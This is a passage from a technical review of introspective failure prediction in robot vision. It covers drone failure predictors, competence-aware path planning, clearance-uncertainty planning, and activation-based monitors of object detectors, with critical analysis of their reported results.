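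The predictor combines two networks with the AlexNet layout. One takes the current image, and the other takes the optical flow over several frames, which shows how the camera has been moving. The predictor uses optical flow because visual odometry often fails when the camera rotates quickly, and a single image may not show the rotation. A final layer merges the two networks' features, and a support vector machine converts them into one score per frame, from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable).

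Daftry and colleagues used 60,000 forest images from several sites, in summer and winter. They trained on 50,000 and tested on 10,000, keeping contiguous sequences together. A random split would have put near-copies of the training images in the test set, because a drone flying at 1.5 metres per second moves only 7.5 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second. The test images still show the same kind of forest as the training images. The dataset was small for training such networks, so the image network started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, and the motion network from weights learned on about 20,000 video clips of human actions.

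The offline test used rejection curves to compare the predictor with the depth program's own confidence measure, the average variance of its depth values in each frame. Discarding frames by the predictor's score reduced the mean depth error more than discarding them by variance, even though the predictor had been trained to predict collision verdicts rather than depth error.

Daftry and colleagues repeated the test with a depth network and an older regression method. They report that the predictor again captured information missing from the methods' own confidence. The advantage was largest for the regression, whose variance ranked frames little better than chance. The regression was also by far the least accurate method. In Daftry's 2016 master's thesis on the same project, *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles*, the error scales run to 16 metres for the regression,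 6 for the depth network and 2 for visual odometry. Daftry and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the predictor for each method. If they didn't, it had probably learned what makes a forest image difficult in general, whereas IVOA's predictors learned the weaknesses of one detector.

In flight, the drone interrupted its planned path when the failure score rose above 0.5, then moved sideways or vertically for three seconds at a time until the score fell. Daftry and colleagues designed these manoeuvres by hand because the depth program was known to struggle with fast rotation and bad light. Moving without turning avoids the rotation, and changing direction can take the camera out of the bad light. The predictor raised alarms on over-exposed images, on fast turns and on open ground, which was not in its training data.

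With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres per second, before the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. An earlier version without the predictor averaged 580 metres, according to Daftry, but that project's outdoor flights totalled only about 2 kilometres, which at that rate means about three or four interventions. The predictor helped more in denser forest, where the drone has less room to correct a mistake.

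The trial doesn't show how much of this gain came from correct predictions. Visual odometry calculates depth from parallax, the shift of objects between viewpoints, and flying straight ahead produces the least parallax. A few seconds of sideways movement should therefore improve the depth map whether or not the alarm was right. Daftry and colleagues didn't test a drone that moved sideways at random times or one that flew more slowly, and either might have achieved part of the gain.

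One set of flights in the thesis comes closest to testing whether the timing of the manoeuvres matters. These flights used the depth program's own confidence in place of the predictor, and they were shorter than the flights with the predictor, which suggests that timing does matter. However, the thesis doesn't report how often each version raised an alarm, so the predictor may also have made the drone more cautious overall. Both versions flew only in forest, with manoeuvres chosen for that drone's known weaknesses.

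### Learning which way to move

Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, used the same drone and failure predictor but trained a second model to choose the response. After an alarm, the drone could move half a metre left or right, or turn 45 degrees left or right, each over five seconds. Turning might help if the sun is shining into the lens, and moving sideways might help if a large trunk fills the view and provides too little parallax.

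Saxena and colleagues had to collect training data by trial and error, but they could not try all four responses on the same failure because the position and light would have changed after the first. They therefore tried one response per alarm and recorded whether the alarm cleared. To save time, they carried the drone through the forest by hand for more than 20 kilometres, which produced 825 alarms. They used several images from each manoeuvre to get 7,539 training examples.

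Two support vector machines use these examples to estimate the probability that each manoeuvre was used, one for cases where the alarm cleared and the other for cases where it didn't. The drone picks the manoeuvre with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second. For example, if turning left has a probability of 0.4 among the successes and 0.2 among the failures, its ratio is 2. If moving left has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, its ratio is 3, so the drone moves left even though turning left is more common among the successes.

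Saxena's 2017 master's thesis, *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, gives the counts for the same experiment. In flight, the learned choice of manoeuvre cleared 110 of 166 alarms (66%), and a random choice cleared 63 of 144 (44%). Both versions responded to every alarm, so the comparison controls for caution, but it tests the choice of manoeuvre and not the alarm itself.

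The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The thesis tabulates 588 manoeuvres from the data collection, before there was a trained model to choose them, and 378 (64%) cleared the alarm. This rate may be higher than the 44% partly because a manoeuvre in the collection runs counted as successful if the alarm cleared at any moment. Even so, the success rate without learning seems to vary a good deal between sets of runs.

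Another problem is that the failure predictor was also used to judge whether the drone had recovered. If the drone turned from a scene that triggered an alarm to one where the predictor missed a failure, the manoeuvre counted as a success.

With the learned responses, the drone averaged more than 1,200 metres between interventions, which according to Saxena was 10 to 20% farther than with hand-designed manoeuvres. The paper and the thesis define an intervention differently. In the paper, an intervention meant that three manoeuvres had failed in a row or that the drone had come dangerously close to an obstacle. According to the thesis, the drone landed after any failed manoeuvre, and the landing did not count as an intervention. The learned responses failed 56 times in tests covering at most about 6 kilometres, so under the thesis's rule the drone would have landed roughly every 100 metres.

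Saxena also tried moving before an alarm. Four classifiers, one per manoeuvre, judged every image and triggered a manoeuvre if they expected it to improve the predictor's score. Most manoeuvres in the training data had changed the score very little, so ordinary classifiers usually predicted no benefit. A second set gave more weight to examples with large changes. The average distances between interventions, from tests over roughly 4 kilometres, were:

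| Version | Distance between interventions |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre after an alarm | 1,232 m |
| Manoeuvre in advance, ordinary classifiers | 948 m |
| Manoeuvre in advance, weighted classifiers | 1,318 m |

Over 4 kilometres, these averages correspond to about three, four and three interventions, so a single incident could change the order. Saxena describes flying with the ordinary classifiers as "akin to flying without introspection", because they rarely triggered a manoeuvre. Yet that version flew much further than the 580 metres flown by the earlier drone, which had no predictor. Either a few manoeuvres make a large difference, or much of the improvement across these studies comes from the flying conditions and other parts of the system.

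Saxena considered a comparison with randomly timed manoeuvres but rejected it as unfair, partly because there was no obvious rule for how often to trigger them. One fair rule would have been to match the 59 manoeuvres that the weighted classifiers triggered in flight, with a control flight making 59 at random moments. The comparison would have been worth making because these drones manoeuvre often. In the data collection, the alarm went off every 24 metres on average. At flying speed, that would be one alarm every 16 seconds, each followed by up to five seconds of slow movement or turning.

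None of the versions stores a record of what the drone has just passed. Saxena notes that after flying past a tree on its left, the drone could respond to an alarm by moving left and hitting the tree.

### Turning depth errors into a route

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) presents CPIP, a system that uses predicted perception errors to recognise places where a wheeled robot is likely to keep failing, such as a glass partition, so that the robot can avoid them. It recognises these places earlier than the usual method, which counts failures on each stretch of the map and so requires the robot to fail at a place before it can avoid it.

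CPIP represents the building or city as a network of places joined by routes. Each route has a travel time and a probability for each type of failure. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task. A non-catastrophic one, such as getting stuck in front of an obstacle that doesn't exist, needs help from a person or another sensor. Each type also has a recovery penalty, and the planner minimizes the expected total of travel time and penalties. Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds but has a 10% chance of a failure that adds 600 seconds. Its expected total is 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 120 seconds. A detour that takes 90 seconds with a 1% chance of the same failure has an expected total of 96 seconds, so the robot takes the detour.

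CPIP computes the failure probabilities in two separately trained stages. The depth-error stage reuses IVOA's network design to find image patches where the stereo depth is probably wrong. The task-failure stage receives only those patches, with the rest of the image blanked out, and estimates the probability that they will lead to each type of failure. It uses one network to process all the patches together in their original positions and another to process them one at a time. CPIP predicts a failure only if both networks' outputs support it.

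Rabiee and colleagues split the estimate because the two kinds of training data differ greatly in quantity. A depth camera can label huge numbers of depth errors automatically, but a robot seldom crashes or gets stuck. A single network trained on whole images and a few crashes could memorize where the crashes happened. Using only the suspicious patches of each image makes this harder. The task-failure stage is still necessary because many depth errors are harmless. A wrong distance for a high shelf doesn't affect the robot, but the same error for a box in its path can cause a collision. The researchers labelled this stage's data by taking the suspicious patches from a fixed period before each recorded failure.

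CPIP then updates its belief about a route each time the robot travels along it. It works with log-odds, l = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of failure:

lₜ = ln(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀.

Here pₜ is the failure probability estimated from the latest images, and l₀ is the starting belief. If the robot starts with a 1% probability and then estimates 30% from its images, the belief rises to 30%. If it estimates 30% again on the next trip, the belief rises to 95%, because the update treats the two estimates as independent and both are far above the starting value. However, two views of the same shiny floor are not really independent, so repeated false alarms could make the robot overconfident that a safe route is dangerous. The mistake could last a long time, since a robot that avoids a corridor collects no new evidence about it.

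The researchers tested CPIP in places neither stage had trained on: a simulated city, a 60-square-metre indoor maze and a whole floor of a building, where a real robot drove more than 1.5 kilometres. The comparison method counted past failures on each route. The table includes both types of failure.

| Test | Tasks | Completed: CPIP | Completed: counting | Failures avoided: CPIP | Failures avoided: counting |
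|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In the simulation, CPIP had 3 failures and the counting method had 17, so CPIP had 82% fewer. CPIP also had fewer failures in the real-world trials, though the numbers there are small. The gap should shrink as the counting method learns which routes to avoid, so CPIP helps mostly during the robot's first days in a new place.

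Extra caution doesn't seem to explain these results. On the simulated tasks that both methods completed, CPIP took no longer on average than a planner that knew the true failure probability of every route. A robot that avoided routes indiscriminately would have made long detours. This comparison is better evidence for the predictor than the drone flights, because false alarms make the tasks take longer.

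In a separate simulated test, CPIP correctly predicted a little over 70% of each type of failure. It mostly missed failures whose causes looked very different from the training examples. It avoided a larger share of failures in the navigation tasks, probably because it could combine evidence from several trips and learn from the failures it did have.

Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict task failures directly from whole images. It performed about as well as CPIP in the city where both were trained, but much worse in the new one. The two-stage estimate therefore seems to help particularly in new places, as its designers intended. However, both cities were simulated, and the real test sites had plain and reflective surfaces, the kinds of hazard that the depth-error stage is good at finding.

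### Keeping more distance

A robot in a cluttered room often has no other route, but it can leave more space around obstacles whose position is uncertain. *MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a wheeled robot that used Depth Anything V2 to estimate depth from a single camera. The network often placed obstacles too far away, by an amount that changed with the scene. With a conventional planner that treated these depths as correct, the robot drove into the obstacles.

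MonoMPC instead treats the estimated depth as evidence of how close the robot will come to an obstacle. A learned model takes the estimated obstacle points, the robot's state and a candidate sequence of steering and speed commands for the next five seconds. It predicts the mean and variance of the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle along the resulting path. The planner then picks commands that balance progress towards the goal against collision risk.

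Suppose the robot has a radius of 30 centimetres and the model predicts that the nearest obstacle will be 50 centimetres from the robot's centre. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, a collision is very unlikely. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, the probability of a collision is about 16%, so it may be worth taking a longer path that stays further from the obstacle.

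The labels come from a lidar. At each moment, the training program calculates 50 random paths and measures how close each would come to the lidar points. This gives 50 labels, including examples of collisions, without the robot hitting anything. CPIP's task-failure stage cannot get its examples this way, because it trains on failures that have actually occurred.

Training on negative log likelihood alone gave poor variances, so Sharma and colleagues added a second objective. The program draws random clearances from the predicted distribution, calculates the collision risk they imply, and penalizes the model when that risk doesn't match whether the path was actually safe. This teaches the model to predict variances useful for deciding whether to take a path.

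The researchers ran each version 60 times among cardboard boxes indoors. For comparison, they used the standard navigation software from ROS, a widely used collection of robot programs, with the same kind of estimated depth:

| Planner | Collisions | Stuck | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoMPC | 6.6% | 0% | 0.32 m/s |
| MonoMPC without the second objective | 28.3% | 0% | 0.35 m/s |
| MonoMPC with almost no variance | 41.5% | 0% | 0.52 m/s |
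| ROS, limit 0.5 m/s | 25% | 51.6% | 0.38 m/s |
| ROS, limit 1 m/s | 48.3% | 48.3% | 0.73 m/s |

The fairest comparison with ROS is at the lower speed limit, where the average speeds are similar. MonoMPC had about a quarter as many collisions and never got stuck. The sevenfold improvement in the paper's abstract matches the collision rates at the higher limit, where ROS drove more than twice as fast. Separate, simpler tests with the goal straight ahead compared MonoMPC with NoMaD, a network that goes directly from images to movement. NoMaD collided in 81.6% of runs and MonoMPC in 8.3%.

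The comparisons between versions of MonoMPC show that the variance matters and that much of the benefit is lost when it is badly trained. The version with almost no variance also drove 60% faster, which probably caused some of its extra collisions. Sharma and colleagues didn't test a variance fixed at the same value for every path, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from adjusting the robot's caution to each path and how much from making it more cautious everywhere.

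Besides predicting failure, MonoMPC can use its mean to correct depths that are consistently too long. It did this in a demonstration with a single box that Depth Anything had placed too far away. Critics of ALERT asked for this kind of correction. It works in MonoMPC partly because the planner needs only one number per path, which is much easier to correct than a whole depth map.

*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) points out that a limit on clearance alone can fail, because a fast robot can stay just above the minimum distance and then have no room to brake. The paper develops a similar clearance model that uses several past images, and also penalizes paths on which the clearance shrinks too quickly. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the remaining margin the robot may use up. Lower values make the robot react to obstacles from further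 away, and a value of 1 gives the simple limit on clearance.

### What each response needs from the predictor

Stopping to recover needs the least information. The robot needs only one score per frame, accurate enough to rank frames so that a threshold works. The score must also arrive in time. The drone's predictor produced two scores a second, so the drone could fly 75 centimetres between them. The robot also needs an action that is safe while its vision is unreliable. A drone can hover safely, but moving sideways may take it into space that its forward-facing camera does not cover.

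To plan routes, a robot needs to predict where its vision will fail and what will happen as a result. A false alarm causes a whole detour instead of a few seconds' delay, and may also affect later trips. The hazard also has to stay in place. A glass wall does, but glare from a low sun may disappear within an hour, and CPIP's update rule doesn't account for the time of day.

A robot that responds to a predicted failure by keeping more distance needs an error estimate in metres for each possible path, just as weighting a camera against other sensors requires physical units. If the predicted standard deviations are far too large, every gap will look blocked, and if they are far too small, the robot will drive as if the depth were exact. Keeping more distance also works only if the image still contains some useful information. When the sun has saturated the whole image, the robot has no basis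 for preferring one path to another and needs to stop or look elsewhere.

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, compared several ways for a simulated lunar rover to respond to a low competency score. The score combines a terrain classifier's confidence with a measure of how familiar the image is, so it mainly detects novelty and isn't learned from measured errors. Some versions of the rover backed up and turned when the score was low. Another version scored each region of the image separately, discarded only the paths that crossed a low-scoring region, and backed up if no path remained. Using the scores greatly reduced collisions with unfamiliar obstacles such as astronauts, and the regional scores particularly helped the rover reach its goal efficiently. With a single score for the whole image, the rover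 has to react to an astronaut well off to one side as if the way ahead were blocked.

A robot can also respond to a predicted failure by changing its camera settings instead of its motion. *ADEPT* (2026) uses predicted depth risk to adjust the camera's exposure and gain (electronic amplification of the image) while leaving the depth network unchanged. Its predictor trains on how much the depth from each image differs from the depth from a better image taken from nearly the same position. Adjusting the camera could have helped the forest drones. Saxena and colleagues found that bad lighting caused most of the drones' failures, including over-exposure that a different camera setting might have fixed without a five-second manoeuvre.

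## Benchmark tests of predictors that read a network's activations

An activation is the number that one unit of a neural network outputs for a particular input. In an image network, most units belong to filters that slide across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that records where the filter's pattern appears. Many object detectors use a network called ResNet-50 as their backbone, the part that turns an image into features. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. For an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each channel is a grid of about 40 by 23, so the whole stage outputs nearly 1.9 million activations.

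An activation-based predictor reads the network's activations through a hook, a few lines of code that copy a layer's output while the network runs. The network's weights stay frozen, so its answers are the same with or without the predictor. But the predictor works only with those weights, because a channel that responds to wheels may respond to something else after engineers retrain the network.

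Most tests of these predictors run object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and people, on public driving datasets that include correct boxes drawn by hand. These tests don't need a robot or a reference sensor, so researchers can compare many methods on the same images.

### Flagging patterns the network has not produced before

An early method needed no examples of failure. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded whether each unit in a layer near the output was on (above zero) or off, so a layer of 40 units gives a string of 40 ones and zeros. After training an image classifier, they ran it on the training images again and stored the patterns from correctly classified images, separately for each class. In use, the monitor checks whether a new image's pattern is among those stored for the class the network chose, and raises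 a warning if it isn't.

Forty units allow about a trillion patterns, so requiring an exact match is often too strict. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accepted patterns that differed from a stored one in a few units. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

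| Units allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Looser matching makes each warning more reliable, but the monitor then misses most errors. In a second test, on stop signs, 54.5% of flagged images were misclassified. The percentages in that test are consistent with a sample of about 240 images, with 11 flagged and 6 of those misclassified, so the figure is very uncertain.

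Cheng and colleagues emphasize that a warning always means the training data produced no similar pattern. The network's answer may still be right when the pattern is unfamiliar, or wrong when it is familiar. The overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that these methods don't settle which layer to monitor or how to handle familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. A predictor has to train on the network's errors to catch those inputs.

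### Predicting how well a detector did on each frame

The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, typically if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. For each class of object, average precision is 1 if the detector finds every object with no false detections, and 0 if it finds no objects. The mAP is the mean of these values over all classes.

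In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a predictor to recognise frames on which this score falls below a threshold. They took the last layer of the detector's backbone and reduced each channel to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. A small network then classified the frame as a success or a failure from these numbers. They trained this network on a part of the dataset that had not been used to train the detector.

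They tested a detector called Faster R-CNN with a smaller backbone (ResNet-18) and a larger one (ResNet-50), on KITTI and on BDD, a more varied set of driving images from the United States. The table gives the AUROC of the predictor and of two simple measures taken from the detector's output:

| | KITTI, small | KITTI, large | BDD, small | BDD, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |
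| Mean confidence of the detections | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| Number of detections | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.368 | 0.363 |

Mean confidence did worse than chance on KITTI. The object count in the last row has an AUROC of 0.110 because Rahman and colleagues assumed that crowded frames would be harder, so they treated a high count as a sign of failure. Treating a low count as the sign of failure instead raises the AUROC to 0.890, which is better than the activations achieved with the same backbone. Low counts predict failure presumably because one missed object lowers the mAP much more in a frame with two objects than in one with twenty. On BDD, the reversed count reaches only about 0.63, so the activations add information there.

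The predictor warned of 52% to 66% of the failing frames at its chosen alarm threshold when the training and test images came from the same dataset.

A detector's mAP can also jump between two nearly identical frames, which causes unnecessary alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore predicts the mAP over ten consecutive frames, using features from every convolutional layer of the backbone. The predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.56 to 0.75 for a version that used only the last layer and 0.53 to 0.65 for one that used the confidence, size and overlap of the boxes.

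The tables are not entirely consistent. In one setting, the monitor caught 95% of the bad windows with a 6.4% false-alarm rate. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.889, but the reported value is 0.873, so the true advantage may be somewhat larger. A drawback of averaging over ten frames is that a pedestrian missed in only two of them may hardly change the score.

*Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2023) keeps the spatial layout that pooling discards. Its predictor, a ResNet-18, takes each channel of the backbone's last layer as a grid. Work on detecting unfamiliar images had suggested that weak activations are mostly unhelpful, so the team first set the smallest 70% to 90% of activations to zero. On BDD, zeroing 75% raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.810 and cut the share of failing frames that the predictor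 missed from 24% to 11%. On KITTI, zeroing 90% raised the AUROC from 0.807 to 0.841, but the share of missed failures rose from 37% to 49%.

These shares depend heavily on where the alarm threshold is set. When Yatbaz and colleagues removed 85% of the values on BDD instead of 75%, the AUROC barely changed (0.807), but the predictor missed 35% of the failures instead of 11%. A low miss rate could mean that the predictor raises more alarms, and the paper doesn't report the matching false-alarm rates.

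The follow-up paper *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) compared the pruned grids with Rahman's pooled statistics on three detectors and two datasets. Each method had the higher AUROC in three of the six cases. The statistics took up 0.03 megabytes per frame and the grids took up 7.9 megabytes, so keeping the spatial layout requires much more data for little or no overall gain in AUROC.

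### Layer Feature Attention

Early layers of a backbone respond to edges and fine texture, and later layers respond to larger structures such as wheels or whole vehicles. A detector might miss a distant cyclist because the fine detail is poor, or a partly hidden van because the overall shape is unclear. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a predictor, Layer Feature Attention, that learns how much to use each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone.

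The predictor first averages every channel over the whole image, which leaves 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers for the four stages. Each stage then has its own learned matrix, which converts its numbers into a vector of a common length d:

z = LN(Wf + b).

Here f holds the stage's averages, W and b are the learned weights, and LN rescales the result so that no stage dominates just because its values are larger.

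The predictor then combines the four vectors through attention, the central operation in transformer networks. It adds a fifth vector, a learned summary token, and compares it with each stage's vector to get a matching score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the four stages score 0, 2, 1 and 1, for example, their weights are 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20 (leaving out the token's attention to itself). The predictor adds information from each stage to the summary token in proportion to these weights, and a small network classifies the result as "error" or "no error". The whole predictor has 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the ResNet-18 that Yatbaz and colleagues used.

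The label is stricter than a threshold on mAP. A program pairs each detection with a true box of the same class if they overlap enough, and the frame counts as an error if any true object is left unmatched. False detections don't make a frame count as an error.

Keser and Knoll tested the method with Faster R-CNN and with DETR, a transformer-based detector. The AUROCs were:

| | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
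|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer Feature Attention | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.805 | 0.716 |
| Last layer only | 0.891 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Output confidence | 0.854 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.701 |

Layer Feature Attention ranked frames best in every case, but on BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, its lead over output confidence was less than 0.02. The tables don't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, so a lead of 0.007 with DETR could be due to chance.

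It is also unclear what the bottom row measures. Keser and Knoll describe this baseline, "SF", as softmax features that use only the detector's confidence scores. But they cite Rahman's per-frame paper, whose method pools activations, and Yatbaz and colleagues use "SF" for that method's "statistical features". If Keser and Knoll ran the method they cite, the row compares two activation-based predictors and gives no evidence about output confidence.

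In one case, with DETR on KITTI, Layer Feature Attention missed 21% of the error frames, while a simpler predictor that used only the last layer missed 6%. Layer Feature Attention had the higher AUROC, so a lower alarm threshold would probably have closed much of the gap. Keser and Knoll attribute the result to DETR's accuracy, which they say left few error frames, but their other figures suggest that most frames contained an error. The single-layer predictor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.952. If that score refers to the error class, about 96% of the predictor's alarms were correct, and with an AUROC of 0.89, such high precision is possible only if most frames contained an error. This is quite plausible, since the label counts any missed object as an error.

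In an ablation on KITTI with Faster R-CNN, the full method achieved an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.820 when all four stages had equal weight and 0.793 with the last stage alone. Using several layers therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over the last stage, and learning their weights accounts for the rest. The second stage received the most attention on KITTI (0.50) and the third on BDD100K (0.67), while the first received almost none on either, so no single layer seems to be the best one to read on both datasets.

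Confidence scores are a weak baseline, because a network's output contains much more than its confidence. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) used more of the output in a test on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around a car from its cameras. It described each predicted map by 167 numbers, including the lengths and curvature of the lanes and how often they duplicated each other. A predictor trained on these numbers recognised badly placed lanes with an AUROC of 0.825. One trained on LaneSegNet's activations reached 0.780, and combining the two gave 0.811.

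The second network, VAD, plans the car's path. A predictor that used only the car's state, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that used VAD's activations. This comparison could have favoured the output-based predictor, because the failure label measured how far the planned path was off. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with labels that depended on other road users and the road's edge, which the output-based predictor could not observe. Adding activations still gave no statistically clear improvement.

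The audit didn't include an object detector, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of Layer Feature Attention. Rahman's results suggest that it might be, at least on KITTI, where the number of detections alone was nearly as informative as the activations, or more informative. A fair test would be to train a predictor on the number, size, position and confidence of the boxes, then check whether adding activations improves it.

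### TRIM: adding the previous frames

A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van disappears gradually, so earlier frames might help predict when a detector will miss them. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this idea by reading the activations of CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in lidar data. Because the study used lidar, it is not evidence about cameras.

TRIM takes activations from up to three points in the detector and describes each channel by five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two blocks from the early and middle parts of the detector, which give 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network uses these numbers from the current frame and the previous three, a span of 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the detector has just missed something. This network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an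 ordinary processor.

The test set contained 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Adding the earlier frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704, with each figure averaged over three training runs. The improvement was much larger than the variation between those runs but smaller than the difference between the validation and test scenes. The same monitor scored 0.736 on the validation scenes. Windows longer than two frames made little difference to the AUROC.

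The choice of layer mattered more than the number of frames. The middle block alone reached 0.694, while the last point, where the detector has combined its features for the final prediction, reached 0.637. Adding that point to the other two lowered the score. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024), an earlier lidar study by the same group, also found early layers better for detecting errors, although using them took more computation. The common practice of reading the last layer therefore seems to be a mistake, at least for lidar.

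Detector confidence, measured as the highest score in the frame, did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. A low score was supposed to indicate an error, but Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object usually contain more objects, so at least one is likelier to score high. A novelty monitor, which measured how far a frame's activations were from those of error-free training frames, reached 0.617. A predictor trained on errors reached 0.679 using the same activations and no earlier frames, so most of TRIM's improvement over the novelty monitor comes from training on errors.

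### How many alarms are right

An AUROC of 0.704 sounds respectable, but a car needs an alarm threshold. The detector missed at least one object in 15.25% of the test frames. In 1,000 frames, about 152 would therefore contain an error and 848 would not. To catch 95% of the errors, TRIM has to accept a false-alarm rate of 0.759. It would then raise about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones, or 788 in total, of which 18% are right. The same calculation for lower targets gives:

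| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 frames | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 279 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 547 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 681 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 788 | 18% |

At the strictest setting, an alarm barely raises the chance that a frame contains an error, which is 15% across all frames. The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the 212 frames without one, about 8 contain an error, or fewer than 4%. A car could perhaps skip an extra check on those frames, but it couldn't brake or hand control to the driver at every alarm, because alarms occur in about four frames out of five. Using the earlier frames prevents about 50 false alarms per 1,000 frames, since the false-alarm rate without them was 0.818. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as a lightweight addition to other evidence, not as a standalone alarm.

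### What a label for the whole frame leaves out

A label that counts any missed object as a failure gives missing a parked car 80 metres away the same weight as missing a child in the road. It also marks crowded frames as failures more often. Suppose a detector finds each object with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. It will miss something in 6% of frames with three objects and in 33% of frames with twenty. A predictor could then get a good AUROC by estimating how crowded the street is, without any information about the detector's weaknesses. Neither *LFA* nor *TRIM* includes a count of detected objects as a baseline, so we don't know how much of their scores comes from crowding.

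Labels based on mAP can hide serious failures. If a detector finds all ten cars in a frame but misses the only pedestrian, its average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0 for people. The mAP is 0.5, and the frame counts as a success because only frames below the usual threshold of 0.5 count as failures. Yatbaz and colleagues show a real case from KITTI in which a detector missed a cyclist whom the car might have hit, but the frame was still labelled error-free.

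The threshold that defines a failure can affect the results more than the design of the predictor. When Yatbaz and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, the AUROC of the same method on KITTI fell from 0.950 to 0.638. A stricter threshold counts more small errors as failures, such as a missed distant car, and these are harder to predict and often matter less. Scores from studies that define failure differently are therefore not comparable, even if the studies use the same dataset and detector.

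Annotation errors also complicate these tests. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms in which the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had left out. They suggest that the predictor can reveal gaps in the annotations. This may help someone clean up a dataset, but the alarms would not have helped a car, because the detector was right about these objects.

One remedy is to count only the objects that matter. TRIM's label covers a corridor 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. This leaves out most of the parked cars in side streets, but the label still doesn't record which object the detector missed or where it was. It also doesn't distinguish an object the detector missed entirely from one it placed more than 3 metres from its true position.

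*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) counts only missed people as failures. Its predictor compares a detector's activations with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose image network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. One aim is to avoid alarm fatigue, in which operators stop responding because most alarms are about harmless novelty. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the predictor accepted, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5%. When several methods for detecting unfamiliar images were used instead, it found about 65%. Part of the gain may again come from rejecting photographs of crowds, which contain many of the people who are hardest to detect.

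Even with a perfect frame-level alarm about people, a robot couldn't steer around a person whose position it doesn't know, or ignore one who is safely behind a fence. Daftry and colleagues used a label for their forest drone that came closer to what a robot needs, because it counted only errors that affected the choice of path. Researchers could label missed objects similarly, by checking whether the planner would have chosen a different path if the detector had found them.

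## Input-based and activation-based prediction compared

IVOA, IV-SLAM and the forest drone's predictor all used camera images, while most of the predictors tested on driving benchmarks used an object detector's activations. This difference probably has more to do with the systems being monitored than with evidence about which approach is better. ORB-SLAM and the drone's odometry program are hand-written, so they have no activations.

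### The case for each

When Daftry and colleagues predicted failure from the input image, most work on robot introspection examined the vision system's output. They objected that someone has to design an output check separately for each system, and that a slow system has to finish running before the check can begin. Predicting failure from the image avoids both problems, as it did for ALERT.

Rabiee and Biswas argue that such a predictor can also be much simpler than the system, because estimating the error is easier than perception. They use few parameters to reduce overfitting.

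An input-based prediction can arrive early enough to change how the system processes the same image. IV-SLAM uses its predicted costs to select where to extract features, which would be impossible if the predictor needed the SLAM program's matches first.

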